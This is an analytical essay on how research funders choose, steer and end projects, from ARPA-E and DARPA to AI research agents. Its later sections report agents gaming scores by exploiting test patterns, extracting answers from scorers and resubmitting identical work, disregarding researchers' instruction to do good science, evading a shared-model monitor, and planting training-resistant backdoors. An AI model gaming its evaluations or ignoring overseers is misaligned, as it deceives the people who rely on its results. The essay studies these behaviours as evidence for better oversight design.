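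Of 165 completed projects, 55% had average scores too low to have won funding if the agency had chosen the same number of proposals in each program by score alone. The share would have been about 69% if the managers had ignored the scores. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if the agency had followed the ranking.

Between two proposals with the same average score, managers tended to favor the one that reviewers disagreed about. A high score from one reviewer helped a proposal, and a low score from another did not hurt it. Averaging tends to reject such proposals, like the unorthodox persister project. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of one enthusiastic reviewer grew.

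Managers also preferred proposals that reviewers had called "creative". At the same average score, a proposal was about 13 percentage points more likely to be funded if a third of its reviewers used the word. But only 2% of reviews used it, and it was one of 15 words that Goldstein and Kearney tested, so the result may be due to chance.

The projects that a ranking would have rejected did about as well as the others in the short term. The ranges in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

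| Outcome by early 2016 | All 165 projects | Difference for projects that a ranking would have rejected | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one paper | 45% | −6 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 points | −20 to +25 |
| Market activity, such as private investment | 32% | +3 points | −14 to +20 |

These ranges are too wide to rule out a large advantage or disadvantage. When Goldstein and Kearney instead ranked proposals by their lowest score, the projects below the cutoff were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

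Even a precise finding of no difference would have two explanations. The managers may have spotted good projects that reviewers undervalued, or the scores may say so little about these outcomes that a random pick from below the cutoff would have done just as well. To tell these apart, one would need to know what the rejected proposals would have produced. Some low-scoring winners may also have been the best of their kind, since managers wanted a mix of approaches and reviewers saw only a few proposals each. (Kearney invests with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.)

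Discretion has a worse record in NIH postdoctoral fellowships. Sampat's *Taking Stock* cites a study by Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness, who found that NIH officials often departed from reviewers' scores and that the fellows they chose this way had worse careers than those chosen on their scores. The officials may have had aims that a career record doesn't capture, such as bringing people into a neglected field, and Sampat recommends studying outcomes related to the agency's mission. Still, the finding suggests that officials who overrule reviewers don't always know better. ARPA-E's managers had designed the program and would supervise the winners, so they had more information and more opportunity to correct a bad choice than an official who awards a fellowship.

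### Changing and ending projects

A manager who can end projects early can start more of them. Suppose the charity has $30 million for a three-year program on persisters. Each team costs $1 million in the first year and $2 million over the next two years, and one approach in five is sound. The charity could fund ten teams for all three years, or it could start fifteen and continue only those that meet a milestone after the first year. If the milestone is good, 90% of the sound approaches and 40% of the unsound ones will meet it.

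| Plan | Total cost | Sound approaches carried to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ten teams, no milestone | $30 million | 2.0 |
| Fifteen teams, good milestone | $30 million | 2.7 |
| Fifteen teams, milestone no better than a coin toss | $30 million | 1.5 |

The charity completes a third more sound projects for the same money if the milestone is a good one, but if it is useless, the charity would have done better to leave the ten teams alone. When half of all teams meet the milestone, the charity gains only if teams with sound approaches meet it more than two-thirds of the time. So the case for active management depends on whether a manager can tell early which projects are failing.

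ARPA-E's managers used this power often, but extended more projects than they cut. On average, the 165 completed projects were planned for 2.2 years and $2.14 million and finished at 2.7 years and $2.38 million. In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that managers changed timelines especially often and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Azoulay and colleagues add that missing a major milestone made termination far more likely.

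Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make research more productive. The difference in early results is consistent with managers correctly identifying weak projects, but also with the cuts disrupting sound ones. Nobody knows what the terminated teams would have found, so the share of sound approaches that met their milestones is unknown, and the whole calculation depends on that share.

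DARPA has changed how it funds research several times. In the 1960s and 1990s it relied on broad calls for proposals and took chances on able people, while its directors in the mid-1970s and from 2001 to 2008 required projects to meet milestones or be ended. Between 2001 and 2008, the share of DARPA's money that went to academic researchers fell by half, though its total funding stayed level. Tony Tether, the director at the time, was also moving the agency toward work closer to military use, so the milestones may have had little to do with the drop.

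### ARPA-E compared with other energy programs

Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti compared ARPA-E's awards with similar ones from the rest of the Energy Department. ARPA-E's awards led to patents more often and to papers at least as often, and were more likely to lead to both. The department's other offices are sharply divided between basic and applied research. Azoulay and colleagues take the result as a sign that ARPA-E works productively between the two.

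Goldstein also worked on a study which found that start-ups with ARPA-E funding did better than other clean-technology companies. She told Federal News Network that the study used patents as a proxy for innovation because cheaper or better products take years to appear. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, she says the comparison matters politically because opponents of the agency assume that risky projects must do worse. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that grew from university research the agency had sponsored.

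A difference in patents can't show that the managers caused it. ARPA-E looks for technology that could be sold and has a team that helps grantees bring their work to market, so its grantees have more to patent and more reason to patent it. A program with the same purpose that selected projects by peer review might have produced just as many patents.

In *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a National Academies committee found clear signs of progress but judged the agency too young and too small to have met its goals. The committee considered the authority of ARPA-E's program managers and the agency's active supervision of projects important. But it adds in the chapter *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* that these features neither ensure success nor are required for it.

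The managers also miss things. Every three years or so, ARPA-E holds an open call for any idea that fits its mission, according to ExecutiveGov. The agency's head says the calls turn up areas it didn't know existed. The Air Force opened its own competitions for much the same reason.

### Medical research in the Second World War

In 1941 the US government set up the Committee on Medical Research, which issued the wartime contracts that the NIH later turned into grants. The Committee worked out its priorities with the military, then invited proposals from universities, firms and hospitals. More than thirty panels of medical researchers and officers graded the proposals, and the Committee usually followed their advice. It then managed the projects closely, bringing investigators together, circulating their progress reports, and extending or ending contracts as results came in and military needs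 changed.

*The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) describes a mixed record. The Committee expected chemists to synthesize penicillin and paid for a large effort that failed, but it had also supported large-scale production of natural penicillin. It persuaded reluctant firms to take part, passed information between them and a government laboratory, and organized clinical trials. When the war began, nobody could make enough penicillin to treat one patient. By 1945 there was enough for civilians.

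The search for new malaria drugs went less well. Researchers identified and synthesized more than 14,000 compounds but struggled to find a substitute for quinine in time. They did establish that an existing drug was safe and effective. Chloroquine, which the program also studied, became a major treatment only after the war.

The Committee spent about $400 million in today's money on roughly 570 contracts. To measure its later influence, Gross and Sampat compared publications from 1930 to 1970 in medical subjects it had funded with those in subjects it had not. Subjects that researchers had barely studied before 1940, such as antibiotics and steroids, grew far more if the Committee had supported them. In established subjects, growth continued much as before and then tapered off. Drug companies also introduced more new drugs in the categories where the Committee had been active.

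This comparison is better than a list of successes because it includes the subjects that led nowhere. But the Committee chose subjects that the war had made urgent, and some of them, penicillin above all, were probably about to grow anyway. The results also reflect the whole wartime effort, including new money, patriotic urgency and a military that would use whatever worked, so we can't tell from them how much the management contributed.

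The Committee's arrangement differed from DARPA's in how projects were chosen. The government set the problems and supervised the work, but panels of experts chose most of the projects. So a funder can manage projects actively without letting one official pick them, though nobody has tested which method would have served the Committee better.

### How much of the evidence is causal

None of these studies isolates the effect of a manager's discretion. The ARPA-E figures are correlations, as Goldstein and Kearney say of their findings on selection. The wartime study is better evidence for the effect of the whole program than for the effect of how the Committee ran it.

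DARPA's reputation depends mostly on successes picked out afterwards, such as the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. Its supporters argue that one such success can justify many failures. That is reasonable, but checking it requires counting the failures and their cost. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever gained access to DARPA's internal archives. The agency has also funded so much computing research over sixty years that many famous inventions would have some DARPA money in their history even if its managers had chosen projects no better than a panel would.

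Azoulay and colleagues suggest that an agency experiment with how long its program managers serve, how often they review projects, and how long and how generously they fund each one. An agency that varied these at random would produce the first causal evidence on how to run an ARPA program.

### A person managing research agents

Choosing the problem is the part of a program manager's job that carries over most directly to AI. ARPA-E lets managers spend up to half their term choosing one, and the experiment at Meta suggests that this effort is worthwhile with AI agents too.

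Stopping a project is easier with agents than with people. When a manager ends a human project, people may lose their jobs, and he never learns what they would have found. With an agent, he can pause the work, save its files and restart it a month later. He can also copy the agent and give the two copies different instructions, as Li and colleagues did once at Meta. If he let a few randomly chosen runs continue after they missed a milestone, he could estimate how often he ends good projects for missing one. The ARPA-E studies lack this figure, and getting it with agents would take only some extra compute.

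Milestones can also keep agents from giving up on an ambitious idea too early, as agents did in the six-day experiment. A manager could require an agent to run a test of a certain size before changing direction. The manager would still need a milestone that the agent can't meet by a shortcut, and an agent that acts on corrections, which not all agents do.

A program manager's own time is harder to increase. An ARPA-E manager with ten teams reads about forty quarterly reports a year, fewer than one a week. In Anthropic's August experiment, a person reviewing every scored attempt by one group of agents would have had a new one to review about every twenty minutes, day and night.

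Close supervision also costs more relative to the work when an AI agent does it than when a human team does. A team with $3 million for three years spends about $2,700 a day. At $150 an hour, the rate in the August study, a full day of an expert's time costs $1,200, less than half of that. Half an hour of that expert's time costs $75, which would pay for between three and nineteen hours of an agent's work at the prices in Anthropic's two experiments. A manager who checks an agent every hour therefore spends far more than he could save by catching its mistakes early. He would do better to let the agent run and check only where an error would be expensive or would spread, such as before a large training run or before other agents build on a result. More frequent checks make sense if the agent controls laboratory equipment or could do damage outside its own project.

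Much of an ARPA manager's value comes from expertise. Managers can sensibly overrule reviewers because they often share the reviewers' background and have spent months asking people in the field what is possible. One person who oversees AI agents on ten unrelated problems can't know all ten fields that well.

The program manager's role as a go-between also changes when the researchers are AI agents. A DARPA manager brings together people who don't normally talk to one another. Research agents can read everything their colleagues write within seconds, and in the August experiment they soon converged on the same methods. So their manager may sometimes need to keep groups apart, at least until each has given its own approach a fair trial.

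### ARIA's AI Scientist call

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a civilian funder in the style of DARPA, has tried to find out what such systems can do. ARIA's *AI Scientist Call*, published in October 2025, offered up to £500,000 each to five or six projects of at most nine months, from a budget of up to £3 million. Applicants needed a system that already worked, as the call did not fund building one. The system had to form hypotheses, design experiments, run them (ideally in an automated laboratory), interpret the results, and write a report that made clear what any human had done to help.

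Each team had to propose two problems, one that it was confident its system could solve and a harder one that the system might fail to solve. Suggested topics included a drug target for a disease in women's health, with a test in human cells, and a way to quickly screen molecules for their ability to carry genes into mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. Asking for two problems tests the applicants' judgment as well as their system. If a team fails at the problem it was confident about, a funder should discount its other claims.

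ARIA borrowed several of the program manager's tools. Teams agree on deliverables, starting with a hypothesis and the first prepared experiments, and by default are paid only after finishing all of them. ARIA's staff hold regular progress meetings, and the agency can end a contract with thirty days' notice if a team fails to deliver. The staff also visit each team once in person to verify that the AI system is doing the work. Besides the usual risk that a grantee does too little, ARIA faces the risk that people do work they credit to the AI. One visit in nine months is weak protection against that, and a complete log of the system's actions would be stronger.

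Antony Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, says in Decoding Science's *On AI Scientists with ARIA's Antony Rowstron and Aayush Chadha* that the call drew hundreds of applications, most of them for specialized systems. He would consider the call a success if it gave ARIA a realistic picture of what these systems can do, a way to evaluate them, and some teams that could join its larger programs. ARIA asked for projects to start in January 2026, so on that schedule the last reports were due by about October. Rowstron said the agency would publish a general summary but no detailed results for individual teams. Other funders will therefore learn more about the state of the field than about why a particular project failed.

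The call is also only an indirect test of a person managing agents, because ARIA supervises the teams, which supervise their systems. What ARIA learns about day-to-day management will depend on how candidly the teams describe their own role.

### An AI as manager, and who answers for it

An AI could already do some of the manager's work, as the supervising agents in Station and Glia do. It could easily read every result, even at one every twenty minutes, and pick out the few that a person should examine. This would ease the shortage of human attention without giving the AI any power over the budget.

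Claude is reportedly weak at choosing goals, which counts against letting it choose the program. Letting it overrule reviewers is also doubtful. A manager improves on a panel only by knowing something the reviewers missed or accepting risks they avoid. An AI manager probably does neither if the reviewers are copies of the same model.

An AI manager may also have a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid. When an ARPA-E manager has a conflict over a proposal, a colleague takes it over. A model made by a company that sells research agents could favor proposals that use that company's products, even if no one intended it to. Scientists also tell program managers about unpublished work, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that an agency loses scientists' trust if it handles their ideas carelessly. Scientists might be less open with an AI manager whose maker could use what they tell it.

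Human program managers already face fairly little accountability. At ARPA-E, the director answers to Congress for the budget and the managers answer to the director. Managers defend their plans to colleagues, who are expected to criticize the ideas hard, and must justify their choice of projects before any money goes out. But managers have usually left before anyone knows whether their programs worked, and a failure need not affect their next job. The main informal check is their reputation in their field, since managers whom other scientists respect can go on to run a laboratory or an agency.

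Discretion also needs political protection. Azoulay and colleagues think ARPA-E collects outside reviews partly because clean energy is easier to attack politically than defense. Such protection can weaken quickly, as it did for the NIH in the 1960s. Lawrence Fountain, a congressman who led a series of investigations, complained that scientists with NIH grants could change their projects and spend the money almost as they pleased. According to Sampat, the agency responded with new rules and paperwork, although Fountain had hardly claimed that the research itself was failing.

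An AI has no future job or standing among colleagues to lose. But a funder can give it the same proposal again with the applicant's university changed and see whether the decision changes, which would be impossible with a person. This test would reveal some kinds of bias better than reputation does, though it would not make anyone responsible for a bad program.

That responsibility would fall on the director who appointed the AI. ARPA-E's director can approve nearly all of his program managers' recommendations because he hired them for their judgment and can question them about each choice. If an AI made hundreds of decisions a day, his approval would become a formality. To keep it meaningful, he could let the AI pause any run on its own but have a person decide whether to end a project, start a program or spend more than a fixed sum.

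## Deliverables and scores as the statement of a goal

Before a director can decide whether a project should continue, someone has to define success. ARIA pays its teams for agreed deliverables, DARPA's managers write milestones into contracts, and Anthropic gave its research agents a score to raise. These measures stand in for the funder's goal, which is usually broader and harder to check, so a researcher who pursues only the measure may neglect the rest of the goal.

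### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) takes its main example from a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop developing students' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing in order to teach the basic skills that standardized tests cover. The usual economic models could not represent the opponents' worry because they gave the worker only one task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks that compete for the same hours.

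Suppose the microbiologist is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and doesn't mind how she divides them between producing papers and checking her results. The charity can count the papers but can't observe the checking. Let the value of her work be the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each, so that unchecked papers are worthless.

| Contract | Hours on papers | Hours checking | Value to the charity |
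|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bonus per paper, but she protects five hours for checking | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Bonus per paper, and she follows the money entirely | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus makes her work a quarter longer and more than doubles her hours on papers, but it leaves the charity worse off. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, even a small bonus produces the bottom row, because an hour of checking tires her as much as an hour of writing and earns no bonus. The best contract is then a fixed salary, even if the charity can count papers perfectly. But if the value to the charity were the total number of hours worked, the bonus would raise it from 40 to 50. The argument for weak rewards therefore depends on how much the funder needs the work it can't measure.

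Often an extra hour on the measured task displaces only part of an hour from the other one. If the measure is exact, the best reward for an hour of measured work is

α = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of one more hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose another hour on papers is worth $100 to the charity and another hour of checking is worth $150. If *k* is 0.4, the charity should pay $40. If *k* is 1, the formula gives −$50, and the charity should discourage further papers. If the researcher dislikes risk, a noisy measure moves the best reward closer to zero.

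Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other remedies. A funder can split the job, giving one person a strong reward for the work that is easy to measure and another a salary for the rest. Or it can restrict the activities that compete for a researcher's attention.

They also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her students answers to the state test to improve her own rating. She gamed the score, which goes further than neglecting creative thinking.

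An AI research agent earns no salary and doesn't tire, but its time and compute are limited, so experiments that might raise its score compete with experiments that can't. The part of the argument about shifting attention therefore applies to an agent that treats the score as its aim. The advice to pay a fixed salary is harder to apply to agents, because it works only if the researcher would do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. A scientist might do so out of taste or professional pride, but whether an agent would depends on its training.

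### Australia's payment for publications

In 1995 the Australian government added publication counts to the formula it used to divide part of its research money among universities. An article in *Nature* counted the same as one in an obscure journal. By 2002 universities received about A$3,300 for each refereed article and five times as much for a book.

In *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, Butler (2004) sorted the journals in the main scientific citation index into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles. She then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

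| Journals | Change from 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change from 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

The formula did not apply to hospitals, government agencies or the national research organization, and they showed no turning point at that time. Newly created universities produced less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. Butler concluded that the formula had caused the increase, and that a scheme designed to reward quality had rewarded quantity.

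There is fairly good evidence that paying by publication count produced more papers, but Butler's claim that it did harm is disputed. Her earlier article, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 OECD countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. The formula can hardly explain that fall, because universities only began reporting their publications in 1993 and the counts didn't enter the formula until 1995. It might explain why, as Butler also reported, the gap between Australia and ninth place kept widening.

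In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer data series and rejected her conclusion. They found that Australia had raised both its share of the world's papers and their quality, and they had trouble finding a decline even when they reconstructed her data. They argued that any effect of payment by output on quality is positive. In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) compared the two findings and asked how they could differ so much.

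The two sides may disagree partly because they mean different things by "worse". Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each group of journals, and its output then grows by the percentages in the right-hand column. It would publish 28 more papers in the most cited journals, but their share of its output would fall from 25% to 21%. That would disappoint a funder that cares about average quality but please one that wants as many good papers as possible. Some of Butler's colleagues read her figures as good news. Different meanings of "worse" can't explain the whole disagreement, because van den Besselaar and colleagues say that quality itself rose. Neither side could observe how Australian research would have developed without the formula.

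The growth in the most cited journals suggests, in terms of the multitask model, that counting papers displaced less good work than its critics feared. But this evidence covers only one country and one measure of quality, and citations would not show whether researchers had cut back on checking.

The count also gained defenders. When the government proposed dropping it in 1999, the association of university heads argued for keeping it, and the government gave way. More than half of the universities, particularly the smaller ones, were getting more than the intended tenth of a major research grant through publications. A funder that scores an AI agent won't face this resistance, because it can change the score overnight and the agent won't lobby to keep the old one.

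### Gaming in Anthropic's experiments

In the April 2026 experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to game. They kept the correct answers out of the agents' workspaces and removed patterns that might give the answers away. The agents still gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some used accidental regularities in the test material to reach right answers without solving the supervision problem. Others kept the luckiest of many attempts or extracted information about the answers from the scoring system.

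When Wen and colleagues patched one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work, which was too strict to be practical. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score.

Wen and colleagues had also set aside harder questions to catch methods that worked only on familiar material. On mathematics and computer code, methods that relied on accidental patterns passed this check, presumably because the harder questions contained the same patterns. A funder therefore can't rely on a hidden test built the same way as the visible one. Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several subjects to work on during the search, then testing their methods on entirely new data.

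For the August experiment on ten faults of AI models, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work. It found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this is most of the cheating, because the model's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The monitor was also the same model as most of the agents, so it may have shared their standard for what was acceptable.

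A rate of 2.4% is low for a single transcript, but if attempts occur independently, about one in nine groups of five transcripts will contain at least one. If agents on a team share findings and code, the others can then build on the tainted result.

The rate of gaming also depends on whether an agent can succeed honestly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents could raise the score honestly by using published remedies. A funder that sets an ambitious target for an unsolved problem should expect more gaming than Anthropic found.

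### Three tasks at Arcadia Impact

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, studied what agents were trying to do at different points in a run. The team gave four to six Claude agents a task and told them how they would be scored. The agents submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and could read one another's work. A hidden test scored every submission, and a public ranking showed the scores. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

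To find out what an agent was aiming for, the team copied its conversation partway through and questioned the copy. A second model then rated the agent's stated aim and its behavior from 0 to 100, where 0 meant the agent was pursuing only the measurement and 100 meant it was pursuing what the researcher wanted. An agent can lie in such an interview, as the team acknowledges, so the record of what it submitted is better evidence.

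One task was to teach a model invented bundles of properties, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing properties when given the others. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought that all the agents had done valuable work. The interviews led the team to some exceptions that the researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public measure as uninformative and begun tuning its work to the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. None of this spoiled the run as a whole.

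The agents' next task was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, that would survive further training of the model and leave its general abilities unharmed. The team had made the scoring too easy, and the agents reached the maximum score almost at once. They then devised harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and eventually found a way to make the backdoor survive. The team considers this by far its most successful run. When it repeated the run with one agent fewer, the agents did much the same.

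The last task was the most open-ended. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers pick up their opinions from Claude. There was no clear test of quality, so a language model judged the posts. The agents almost immediately worked out how the judge behaved and concluded that its scores were noisy. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score. The researchers stepped in and asked them to do good science, but the agents gave priority to their original instruction to maximize the score.

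A second run with a different model, more time and no intervention followed the same pattern. After a restart cleared its memory of the run, one agent returned to real research, collecting data from an online forum. It held first place for a while, then lost it and went back to trying to raise its score.

The team explains the backdoor result by saying that agents who could no longer pursue the letter of the task were free to pursue its spirit. This closely fits the multitask model. Once a score is at its maximum, more work cannot raise it, so the agent is in the position of a researcher on a fixed salary. The result suggests that current models in that position will do useful work that isn't measured.

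But the tasks differed in more than their scores. Agents can test for themselves whether a backdoor survives training, so they could build a better measure when the official one failed. Nobody has an equally clear test of a good argument. The agents writing the blog post were also given its conclusion in advance, and the team thinks this may have led them to infer that misrepresentation was acceptable. The evidence comes from only three tasks, two of which the team ran twice, and the team itself judged which runs had gone well. In the backdoor runs, the agents' reports also became so hard to follow that the researchers struggled to verify the work.

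Noise in the scores explains why resubmission helped. If a judge's scores for the same text vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten identical submissions will score about 4.6 points above the text's average. A funder can remove most of that advantage by scoring the leading entries again and using only the new scores, but it can do little about an agent that has learned what the judge likes.

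### Whether anyone can check the direction

In all of these experiments, a person could eventually tell whether the agents had done what was wanted. Bowkis and colleagues consider research where people can't reliably tell. They describe a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. At first, people choose the directions and assemble the evidence. Later, the agents propose new lines of research and new measures, and people act much like a funder evaluating the results of its grants.

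Bowkis and colleagues argue that this final judgment is among the hardest parts of the work. Some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment of them is systematically flawed. They count steering a body of research among these tasks, since it means judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. They mention steering only in a footnote and give more space to two other tasks: deciding whether a test measures what matters, and combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same error.

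Shared errors can greatly change a conclusion. Suppose a reader thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then reads ten papers that each report that it passed a test. A safe system always passes these tests, and an unsafe one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on one false assumption that makes any system pass, the chance falls only to about 9%, even if every paper reported its result correctly.

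People make such mistakes without AI. Nineteenth-century physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes by AI agents may be harder to catch. Training that rewards human approval leaves behind the errors that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect from a colleague, share the same training, and produce more than anyone can read. When agents start to write their own measures, a flaw in one measure affects all the later work that tries to score better on it. Arcadia's backdoor agents had reached that stage, and their success rests partly on tests they wrote themselves.

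A funder that knows AI papers contain hidden errors can partly protect itself by trusting them less. Each paper will then change its mind less, and the main harm will be wasted research rather than false confidence. The funder would still have to guess how much less to trust the papers, and an adjustment chosen for single papers will be too small for a hundred papers that share a flaw.

Held-out tests are a more practical answer, and the August experiment is the best evidence for them. The agents' best methods still worked when Anthropic tried them on tests the agents had never seen, on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model, which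 had gone through Anthropic's full training.

Tests are useful only if agents cannot tune their work to them. Keeping the answers secret is not enough if agents see a score after every submission. At Arcadia, the answers to the hidden test were secret but the scores were not, so an agent could use the scores to tune its work to the test.

Even a perfectly secret test has limits. Anthropic points out that some faults are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them, and that it checked for damage to only certain abilities. Held-out tests can show that a method works beyond the problems on which agents developed it, but not that the funder chose the right faults to work on or that no other line of research would have achieved more.

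Bowkis and colleagues suggest practicing on finished research that is too recent to appear in a model's training data. A funder could ask an agent to rank several directions based on what was known at the time, then compare the ranking with what happened. A model's training data usually ends only a year or two before the test, so this would work for fast-moving fields such as machine learning, but the charity would learn little about persisters from it.

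The danger also differs between fields. Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI safety because a wrong verdict could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the error. If the charity backs the wrong approach to persisters, it will lose years and money, but infected mice will keep relapsing, so someone will eventually notice and the charity can correct the mistake.

### A purpose instead of a goal

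Asaria and colleagues, who run the system in which agents compete for grants of compute, propose to avoid gaming by giving agents "a purpose, not a goal". An agent with a goal tries to reach a particular outcome, such as halving relapse in infected mice, while an agent with a purpose works as a researcher whose job is to advance the field. When an agent has a purpose, a negative result, a claim it narrowed after a failed test, and a well-argued decision to stop all count as results.

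In practice this takes more than a change of wording. The system Asaria and colleagues describe accepts reasoned refusals and includes investigators that specialize in replications and stress tests, and a proposal to test a claim can win compute whether or not the claim survives. But they have not decided whether a well-executed negative result should count as a success in an investigator's reputation. If it doesn't, and reputation influences later grants, investigators will have a reason to avoid negative results whatever their stated purpose.

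Asaria and colleagues report one direct test, in which they asked a group of agents for tighter limits on the Ramsey number R(5,5), with proofs that a person could check by hand. R(5,5) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either five who all know one another or five who are all strangers. Mathematicians know only a range for it, from computer searches. The agents found no tighter limits and did not make any up. They reported the tightest limits they could verify and explained where each manual technique fails.

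A funder would want a researcher to behave that way on a problem that may be too hard to solve. But no other group received the same problem with a score to raise, so the purpose may have made no difference. An invented proof is also fairly easy to expose, so mathematics is an undemanding test of honesty.

Arcadia's blog post is evidence against relying on words alone, since its agents kept chasing the score after the researchers had asked for good science. A programmer who read the post described a smaller case. The programmer had told Claude that its true aim was to do well on a test it would never see, and that the visible score was only a stand-in. Claude still spent the last 13 of its 20 submissions on minor variations of one solution, trying to get a luckier visible score. These are anecdotes, but both suggest that stating a purpose has little influence when agents are also given a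 ranking.

Stating the goal as a purpose could also worsen another problem, which is that agents give up too early. In the six-day experiment on open-ended research, agents gave up on ambitious ideas after one small test. Letting an agent count a reasoned decision to stop as a result makes giving up even easier.

The backdoor runs suggest a compromise: a funder could set a score that matters only up to a threshold, as a deliverable does, and state a broader purpose for the work beyond it. Agents would have to show basic competence but would gain nothing from scoring above the threshold. Arcadia arrived at this arrangement by accident, and nobody has tested it deliberately.

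A funder could test whether replacing a score with a purpose had worked by giving the same model the same problems and compute under two briefs, one with a visible score and a ranking and the other with only a purpose. The funder would have to judge the results by something other than the score it had removed. Some of the problems should be impossible. An agent fails if it claims to have solved an impossible problem or gives up on a solvable one. Counting only false claims would make an agent that always gives up look ideal.

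For open questions, the funder would also need experts to read the results without knowing which brief produced them, and other teams to try to replicate a random sample of the findings, including the negative ones. Replication matters more, because experts reading a polished report can make the errors of judgment that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Asaria and colleagues have proposed comparing their system with other ways of organizing agents. That comparison would test the calls, the judges and the grants together, so a good result would not show whether the purpose contributed to it.
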